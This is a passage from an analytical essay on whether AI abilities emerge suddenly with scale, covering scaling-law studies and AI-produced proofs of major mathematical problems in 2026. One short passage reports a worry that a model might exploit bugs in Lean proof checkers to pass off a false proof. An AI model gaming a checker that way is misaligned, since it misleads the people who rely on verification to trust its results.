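| HumanEval, second set of models | 4.40% | 4.28% |
| Reasoning about dates | 0.352% | 0.346% |
| Naming a film from emoji | 0.311% | 0.261% |

The paper emphasizes its near-perfect first result most, but the film test is more relevant here because it is a standard example of an ability that appears suddenly. The prediction for that test was 19% too high, which is still impressive for a score that would round to zero on most tests.

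The same formula also exposes a gap in the metric objection. The simpler fit to all the HumanEval questions together gave α = 0.29. By that formula, a model would need to grow from about 100 million parameters to about 800 billion for its score to rise from 0.1% to 60%, the range in the ten-step example. For the same rise to happen within a tenfold increase in size, α would have to be about 1.1. All-or-nothing scoring hides the early gains, but it produces a steep jump only if the loss on that particular task falls much faster than it did on HumanEval. (The formula may of course fail so far beyond the sizes the team trained.)

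Performance on some tasks did improve faster than the law predicts. The team tried eight BIG-Bench tasks that require a model to follow an unusual pattern from a few examples. On five of them, performance grew at an increasing rate as the models got larger, which the team calls "accelerated emergence". On the other three, the smallest models sometimes failed in all 100,000 attempts, so there was too little data to tell.

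According to a proof in the paper, sudden jumps can't come from a problem having many steps. If every step follows the law at its own rate, the easy steps drive early progress and the hardest one limits later progress, so growth slows. The team suggests instead that a model may contain several ways of solving a problem and that its score follows whichever works best. An invented example shows how two smooth laws can then produce a jump.

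| Parameters | Success with method A | Success with method B | Observed score |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 billion | 2% | 0% | 2% |
| 1 billion | 5% | 0% | 5% |
| 10 billion | 9% | 14% | 14% |
| 100 billion | 15% | 82% | 82% |

An analyst who had tested only the two smaller models would expect about 15% at 100 billion parameters. More sampling wouldn't improve the forecast, because nearly all of the smaller models' successes come from method A. There is little evidence that anything like this happens in real models. The team tested only 20 questions per task on models of at most 2.4 billion parameters, and describes its check of the explanation as superficial.

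### How often single tasks follow a smooth law

In *Scaling Laws Are Unreliable for Downstream Tasks*, Lourie, Hu and Cho (2025) sorted 46 tasks from an earlier study by how accuracy changed as loss fell. Accuracy improved smoothly and predictably on only 18 of them (39%). On the other 61%, it got worse with scale, rose and then fell, showed no trend, was too noisy to fit, or jumped suddenly. Only the sudden jumps would count as emergence, so fewer than 61% of the tasks showed it.

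Some of the irregularity also comes from how researchers run their tests. On a set of common-sense questions, scores rose and fell in one study but closely followed a scaling law in another, which used more answer options. A reading test called BoolQ showed no trend in the second study because that study's models covered too narrow a range of losses. Even the choice of text for measuring loss can reverse a comparison. On one question-answering test, models trained on one web dataset seemed to improve sooner than models trained on another when researchers measured loss on web text, but later when they measured it on computer code. Lourie and colleagues think better techniques may eventually make such laws more reliable.

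In *Neural Neural Scaling Laws* (Hu, Pan and colleagues, 2026), the same three researchers and two colleagues argue that no simple formula can describe how accuracy changes across tasks, because it rises on some, levels off on others and declines on others. They instead trained a small neural network on 9,504 records of how accuracy changed during training. Given the first fifth of a new training run, the network predicted later scores on 66 tasks with an average error of 2.0 points. S-shaped laws had an average error of 3.6 points, even though the team gave them the true future loss.

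On MMLU, the S-shaped laws had an average error of 3.6 points, barely better than the 3.9 points from always guessing the test's past average. Most of the models were small, so there was little variation in MMLU scores to predict. The S-shaped laws' errors were also about four times as large on unfamiliar model families as on repeat runs of familiar ones. That makes the Performance Law's success with large models from several developers more surprising, though the tasks differed: Michael Hu's team forecast scores during training, while Wu and Tang predicted only final scores.

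### Training the same model many times

Developers usually train a large model only once at each size, so their results can't show how much was due to chance. In *Random Scaling of Emergent Capabilities*, Zhao, Qin and colleagues (2025) trained small transformers hundreds of times at each size, changing only the random seed, which sets the starting parameters and the order of the data. After the models learned to add numbers with up to 35 digits, the team tested them on 40-digit numbers.

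At many sizes, the runs fell into two groups, one that could add the longer numbers and one that mostly couldn't. The share of successful runs rose gradually as the models grew. Suppose a successful run scores 80% and a failed one 5%, and the chance of success at four increasing sizes is 10%, 30%, 60% and 90%. The average score rises steadily, from 12.5% to 27.5%, 50% and 72.5%. But a developer who trains one model at each size will most likely see scores of 5%, 5%, 80% and 80%, and report that the ability appeared suddenly.

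The suddenness is in whether an individual model learns the skill, which is not where either side of the debate had looked for it. Each model either learns the skill or fails to, and the two groups remained distinct when the team used a continuous measure of error. But the size at which a series of models suddenly improves depends partly on chance, and another series with different seeds may improve smoothly.

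The addition experiments also showed a true minimum size. Models with a single layer never succeeded on the longer numbers, however wide the team made them, and the first successes came abruptly at three layers in one series and at a slightly greater width in another. *Mechanism and Emergence of Stacked Attention Heads in Multi-Layer Transformers* (2024) describes a similar limit for a retrieval task, which a transformer can't solve at a given difficulty unless it has enough layers. Changing the metric wouldn't remove such a limit. In the addition experiments, however, the minimum was well below the size at which most runs succeeded, so the jump in a typical series happened above it.

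Zhao and colleagues couldn't afford to train large language models hundreds of times, so they took Qwen2.5 models, reset the last attention layer and the output layer to random values, and trained 80 copies on news text mixed with MMLU questions. With 10% MMLU questions, the copies of the 0.5-billion-parameter model split into two groups. One scored near zero because it couldn't produce an answer in the right format, and the other scored 25% or more. All 80 copies of the 1.5-billion-parameter model scored around the level of guessing or above. Retraining from reset layers is only a substitute for full retraining, and the split again mostly reflects the format of the answers.

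### Why averages are smooth

Average scores across many tasks are much more predictable than scores on individual tasks. Epoch AI found in 2023 that average scores on BIG-Bench and MMLU followed a fairly smooth S-curve across 36 model sizes and five orders of magnitude in compute. The same method predicted scores on more than half of the individual tasks with less than 10% error, but it was far off on some, especially multiple-choice ones. It also needed some early progress on a task, because scores close to guessing give little indication of how steeply performance will rise.

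A benchmark's average score can rise smoothly even if the score on every task jumps. If each of 50 tasks goes from 0% to 100% at its own critical scale, and ten of these scales are spread evenly over every tenfold range of compute, the average rises by 20 points for each tenfold increase. If every task instead improved gradually by 20 points per tenfold increase, the average would be practically the same, and a law fitted to either average would predict the other equally well. A good fit is therefore not evidence for or against sudden abilities.

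Pretraining loss might be smooth for the same reason. Schaeffer and colleagues mention a hypothesis that language consists of many separate skills, that larger networks learn more of them, and that a network can do a task once it has learned every skill the task needs. If so, a smooth loss curve is the sum of many small jumps.

MMLU averages scores across 57 subjects. If a model suddenly went from 30% to 80% in one subject, its overall score would rise by less than one point, well within the Performance Law's average error. Four or five subjects would have to jump together to match that error. This happened once in MMLU's history, because all 57 subjects depend on the ability to handle multiple-choice questions. An average stays smooth unless many of its tasks depend on the same missing ability.

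### A jump in a backward fit

Suppose a researcher fits a smooth scaling law to large recent models and applies it to older and smaller ones. The pattern of residuals depends on whether the ability needs a minimum scale and on how improvements in methods have affected performance. The numbers below are invented.

| Model | Fixed minimum scale | Methods improved equally at every scale | Methods lowered the minimum scale |
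|---|---|---|---|
| Small and old | −20 | −10 | −20 |
| Small and recent | −20 | 0 | 0 |
| Large and old | 0 | −10 | 0 |
| Large and recent | 0 | 0 | 0 |

The small old model falls short in every case, so the small recent model and the large old one are the informative ones.

The Performance Law's residuals look most like the case where better methods lowered the minimum scale. The small GPT-3 and PaLM models scored far below the law's predictions. Llama 3.1 8B and Qwen 2 7B, which are also small but date from 2024, did not, and neither did the large, older Gopher and Chinchilla. The full GPT-3 is an exception, because it was large but still scored far below its prediction. It was the first model in its family to beat guessing on MMLU, so it may have only just begun the gradual improvement that Du's team observed above the threshold.

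The effect of training models on multiple-choice questions supports this reading. MMLU scores jumped as models grew, and as developers changed their training methods, the jump began to appear in smaller models.

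## Mathematical research by AI in 2026 as a test of new ability

Open problems in mathematics, unlike MMLU's questions, can test whether a model can do something nobody has done before. Over six months in 2026, AI systems went from solving a fairly well-known problem to solving the most famous one in mathematics, as Williams (2026) recounts in *An Anthropic mathematician just solved math’s most famous problem*. These results are the strongest candidate so far for a new kind of ability, one that earlier systems couldn't have reached on any affordable budget.

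### The Riemann hypothesis

The Riemann zeta function takes complex numbers as inputs. Its zeros, the inputs that make it equal zero, determine how the prime numbers are spread among the whole numbers. Apart from the well-understood zeros at the negative even numbers, every zero has a real part between 0 and 1. The Riemann hypothesis, proposed in 1859, states that this real part is always exactly 1/2. If it is true, the standard estimate of how many primes there are up to x is never off by much more than the square root of x. For example, there are about 2.2 × 10¹⁸ primes below 10²⁰, and the estimate would be off by less than 20 billion, which is under one part in 100 million.

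On November 20, 2026, Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, released a proof he had found with Claude. Mowshowitz (2026) quotes his account of the work in *Claude and Levent Alpöge Prove the Riemann Hypothesis*. The proof builds on Stepanov's argument for a simpler setting, in which polynomials take the place of whole numbers. That argument depends on repeated zeros. A polynomial of degree 1,000 has at most 1,000 zeros, counting repeats, so if every point of interest is a zero repeated ten times, there are at most 100 such points. Finding repeated zeros involves derivatives, which whole numbers don't have.

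Alpöge had combined two ideas in a toy version of the problem and worked out which real situation corresponded to it. Claude then suggested imitating repeated zeros with a long chain of theta lifts, operations that carry highly symmetrical functions from one setting to another. For primes up to X, the chain has length √X, or 1,000 for primes up to a million. Alpöge says he chose the direction and Claude "far outpaced me near the finish line". His timeline covers 41 days and starts on October 6 with a related result by OpenAI's AI, so the proof also built on a rival company's work.

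The proof is 17 million lines of Lean, a programming language in which a computer can check every step of an argument. The Lean and Mathlib communities certified it the next day in *Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026). Experts had vetted the formal statement of the hypothesis, dozens of people compiled the code, two independent tools confirmed that it proves exactly that statement, and several proof checkers accepted every step. *Verification files for the Lean proof of the Riemann Hypothesis* (Sutherland, 2026) counts 175,187 modules, none of which failed.

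The number of checkers mattered because AI models had become good at finding bugs in them. *Riemann con leche* (Breitner, 2026) describes a worry that a model might exploit such a bug instead of finding a real proof, though Breitner has never seen a model try this without being asked. He wrote one of the two checkers that have been formally proved never to accept a false result.

People can hardly read the proof, however. Romero (2026), in *AI Just Cracked the Hardest Problem in Mathematics. It Will Change Everything*, reports that Alpöge's attempt at a version for human readers passed 250,000 pages. De Toffoli and Duede, in *AI's Riemann "proof" is an empty triumph*, argue that this one doesn't qualify as a proof because a proof has to give people insight. This is a reasonable objection to claims about what mathematicians have gained so far, but a weaker one to claims about the system's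 ability, because it found a correct argument that no one had found in 167 years.

### Two results on linear programming

Four days later, OpenAI released solutions to two problems in linear programming. Huiberts's *The poly Hirsch conjecture is solved! And strongly poly LP!* calls them the two big open problems in optimization. Linear programming is the search for the best plan when the goal and all the limits are linear. For example, a factory might look for its most profitable output from fixed supplies of steel and labour. The permitted plans form a polyhedron with d dimensions and n flat sides. If a best plan exists, there is normally one at a corner.

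The simplex method, a standard way of solving these problems, walks along edges from corner to corner, so it can't be fast if some corners are very far apart. Hirsch asked whether the distance between two corners is always at most n − d edges, where n is the number of sides and d is the number of dimensions. A cube has six sides and three dimensions, and no two of its corners are more than three edges apart. Francisco Santos found a counterexample in 2010, but it exceeded Hirsch's limit by only 5%, and mathematicians turned to asking whether any polynomial in n and d, such as n²d, could serve as a limit. OpenAI's proof shows that none can. A simplex method that visits only exact corners therefore can't run in polynomial time on every problem.

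The other result is a strongly polynomial algorithm. In the older ellipsoid method, the number of arithmetic steps can grow with the number of digits in the data, so writing the factory's prices to 1,000 digits instead of ten may mean more steps as well as longer ones. In a strongly polynomial algorithm, the limit on the number of steps depends only on n and d. Together, the two results imply that the new algorithm can't work by moving along edges between exact corners, which is how many researchers had hoped to get a strongly polynomial algorithm.

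Mathematicians had already worked on these problems. *The Polynomial Hirsch Conjecture Is False and Other Big News* (Kalai, 2026) describes an online collaboration that Kalai ran on the Hirsch question in 2010, which did not settle it. The same OpenAI release also included a solution to the sunflower conjecture, the subject of his second collaboration. Experts had disagreed about whether the polynomial Hirsch conjecture was true, so the model had no consensus to confirm, whereas most experts believe the Riemann hypothesis.

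The disproof matters less in practice. Huiberts cites an AI model's reading of the paper, which says the smallest polyhedron the paper constructs has 10^(10¹⁹) dimensions. Real simplex software also changes the limits slightly as it runs, and Huiberts and colleagues had already proved that a method of this kind takes polynomial time.

OpenAI attributes the results to an unnamed internal model. The proofs are machine-checked, and Huiberts accepted the disproof because of its Lean certificate, without reading the disproof itself. Faisal (2026), in *OpenAI's AI Disproves the Polynomial Hirsch Conjecture in a 57-Page Preprint*, notes that OpenAI hasn't disclosed the computing time, the model's instructions or how much researchers guided it.

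### What produced the proofs

OpenAI disclosed more about two earlier achievements. In September it solved the Navier–Stokes problem, one of seven problems that each carry a $1 million prize from the Clay Mathematics Institute. OpenAI's *On the Navier–Stokes Millennium Prize Problem* (2026) presents a proof that the equations for smooth fluid motion can break down in finite time. According to Free Press Journal's *OpenAI Publishes 722 AI-Generated Math Manuscripts From An Unreleased Model*, OpenAI published 722 manuscripts in October on 372 groups of related results, after its model had tried roughly 4,000 problems.

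According to ClawBeat's *OpenAI's secret model settles a $1M math problem* (2026), about 10,000 agents worked on Navier–Stokes, at a cost in the millions of dollars. They took 88 hours, or 880,000 agent-hours if all of them ran throughout. But OpenAI's *Sharing AI progress in mathematics* estimates that the average October result took only about as much compute as a customer could use in three hours of ChatGPT Pro. Large teams of agents may have been essential for the hardest problem, but they can't explain most of the October results.

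A better model is a more likely explanation for those. *On the Navier–Stokes Millennium Prize Problem* (Willison, 2026) quotes OpenAI giving a "step change in performance of our internal model" as one reason for starting the Navier–Stokes effort. OpenAI doesn't explain what caused the step change. With the October results it published compute estimates, statistics on the problems attempted and ten summaries of the model's reasoning, but these describe how it used the model, not how it trained it. OpenAI's pretraining loss was falling unusually fast in 2026, so better pretraining plausibly contributed. Reinforcement learning was probably improving as well, and outsiders can't separate the two effects. They have even less information about the Riemann proof, because the passages Mowshowitz quotes credit only "Claude", with no version or budget.

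Formal checking could help a great deal during a search for a proof. Suppose a proof needs 200 intermediate results and a model gets each one right 95% of the time. It completes the whole proof about once in 28,500 attempts. If a checker can test each result separately, the model only has to repeat the ones that fail, and needs about 211 attempts at single results. But a checker can't choose which 200 results to prove. In the Navier–Stokes case, OpenAI's agents reached their solution first, and GPT-6 Astra then spent 17 hours turning it into Lean and verifying it, so checking apparently wasn't how the agents found the proof. Checking may have helped more in training, where a reward for correct proofs would be easy to compute.

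People also contributed information that doesn't appear in any compute estimate. OpenAI launched its agents after hearing rumours that someone had solved two of the Millennium problems. Alpöge and Tristan Buckmaster of New York University had been working on related problems for almost a year, using Claude and OpenAI's Codex, and had put their drafts into Codex. OpenAI told Buckmaster that its model hadn't looked up user data, but he says the company didn't answer when he asked again about training. If the model was trained on the drafts, the September result is weaker evidence of what it could do alone. This doubt doesn't apply to hundreds of October results in unrelated fields.

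### The case that old curves simply continued

AI has improved at mathematics fairly gradually over a long period. In 2020 only the largest GPT-3 model could add three-digit numbers with any reliability, and it got about one sum in five wrong. The best scores attainable by 13-billion-parameter open models on the hardest problems of the MATH benchmark later rose from 3% to 94%. Google DeepMind reached silver-medal standard on the problems of the 2024 International Mathematical Olympiad, and in October 2025 a Lean proof written largely by prompting an AI settled Paul Erdős's problem 707. The Lean FRO, which develops the Lean language, lists both results in its history. In May 2026 an OpenAI model resolved Erdős's unit distance conjecture, which had been open for 80 years.

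Even the last steps came in stages. Howlett reports in *No, Anthropic's AI didn't just solve math's hardest problem* that in August, Claude failed to prove the Riemann hypothesis but made progress on a related problem. The October release included the quasi-Riemann hypothesis, which rules out zeros with real parts too close to 1 but does not require them all to have real part 1/2. A proof of the full Riemann hypothesis followed in November. Progress in game theory was also gradual. The *OpenAI Math Collection* (2026) lists quasi-polynomial algorithms for several kinds of games in October, and Kalai reports a faster, polynomial algorithm for stochastic games with perfect information seven weeks later.

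Steady improvement can look like a break when people hear only about the first success. Take the S-curve that the Epoch Capabilities Index uses, with a slope of 1, and a problem five units harder than a model's capability. The model solves it in 0.7% of attempts. After a gain of three units it solves it in 12%. To the public, the problem goes from unsolved to solved, although nothing happened except three units of ordinary progress. With 100 independent attempts and a reliable checker, the weaker model would already have had an even chance. (Real attempts aren't independent. If a model lacks the key idea, all hundred may fail for the same reason.)

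Buckmaster and Alpöge's work is close to an experiment with weaker models. They had a breakthrough on August 15, before OpenAI launched its agents, and the OpenAI model they mainly used was GPT-5.6 Sol, which was older than the internal model. Two experts working for months could apparently make up for much of the difference between the models. In November they announced a stronger solution than OpenAI's.

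### The case for a difference in kind

The forecasters' surprise is some evidence against a steady trend, because a trend that was easy to see should have produced better forecasts. Superforecasters had given a 10% chance that AI would solve another Millennium problem by the end of the year. In July, forecasts on the site Metaculus put a proof of the Riemann hypothesis in the 2040s, and just before the proof came they still put it around 2035. The mathematician Terence Tao had recently speculated about a date of 2050. But forecasters were predicting a single all-or-nothing event, and they might have missed it even if the underlying ability had grown smoothly.

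Mowshowitz quotes a better argument from Eliezer Yudkowsky. After the earlier successes, it was still reasonable to wonder whether AI was solving only the famous problems that happened to suit it. But for decades, people had named the Riemann hypothesis as the sign to watch for, so nobody could say that an AI company had chosen it afterwards because it turned out to be easy.

Tao had also said in March that a proof would take either a new type of mathematics or a new connection between areas that mathematicians hadn't linked before. Quanta Magazine's *AI Proved the Quasi-Riemann Hypothesis. What Happens Now?* (2026) reports that human experts have worked through the quasi-Riemann proof and that it introduced no new concepts. Alexander Dunn, some of whose techniques it used, called it "a surprising synthesis of well-known ideas". This fits Tao's second description and means that AI can settle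 a question of this importance without inventing a new type of mathematics. Nobody can yet tell whether the far longer Riemann proof contains one.

The ability is new in kind compared with the models of 2020, but the evidence suggests it is a continuation of what the public models of mid-2026 could do. GPT-3, a 2020 model, could take in only about 2,000 tokens at a time and struggled with school algebra, so it probably would not have found any of these proofs in any practical number of attempts. The 2026 results came in stages, and experts using the public models were already close to one of the biggest results.

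OpenAI could test directly whether its October results fit an earlier trend by giving the same roughly 4,000 problems to several older models, first with the same budget and then with ten and a hundred times as much. The results would fit if success rates rose smoothly from one model to the next and larger budgets let the older models catch up, but not if the older models solved none of the problems at any budget. The October model itself left most of the problems unsolved. It produced about one group of results for every eleven problems it tried, and OpenAI acknowledges that some of those without a Lean proof "could have issues".

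### Work without a proof checker

In a November 2026 test that Hong described, Epoch AI gave six recent models tasks from its own work and graded the results by hand against the standard it expects of employees. No model met that standard on any task. Claude Fable 5.2 averaged 82% and GPT-6.2 Astra 65%, and two Claude models matched a contractor at analyzing a data center. On research tasks, the models reused existing ideas, settled for their first attempts and had trouble identifying the important findings. They also preferred their own output to better work by people.

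The proofs don't contradict these scores, partly because OpenAI's came from models it hadn't released. The quasi-Riemann proof was important research that reused existing ideas, so reusing ideas can't be what keeps AI from doing such research. Settling for a first attempt is a more serious weakness outside mathematics than within it. A proof checker rejects a bad attempt at once, so a system can discard thousands of them, but no program can detect that a report has missed its most important finding. A model that can't judge this itself gains little from more attempts. Williams raises the possibility that models could solve the hardest problems in mathematics and still struggle to plan a wedding.

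The AI100 report, from Stanford University's long-running study of AI, says that scaling is reaching limits. If that means AI abilities in general are about to level off, the results of 2026 contradict it for mathematics, where progress was faster between May and November than in any earlier half-year. It could also mean that each further increase in pretraining improves models less than the last. The 2026 proofs neither support nor refute that claim, since nobody outside the companies knows how much pretraining contributed to them. Developers may also run short of money, chips or electricity at some point, but the proofs are no evidence about when.

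Naam's comparison of estimated time horizons with real work at OpenAI and Google is harder to answer with mathematics. He is concerned with how well test results carry over to ordinary work, and a solved problem in number theory doesn't bear on that. Time horizons can't measure the proofs either, because they depend on how long people take to complete a task, and no one had proved the Riemann hypothesis before Alpöge and Claude did. The stronger claim, which goes further than Naam's, that AI improves only on tasks people have already mastered is wrong, at least for problems where a computer can check the answer.
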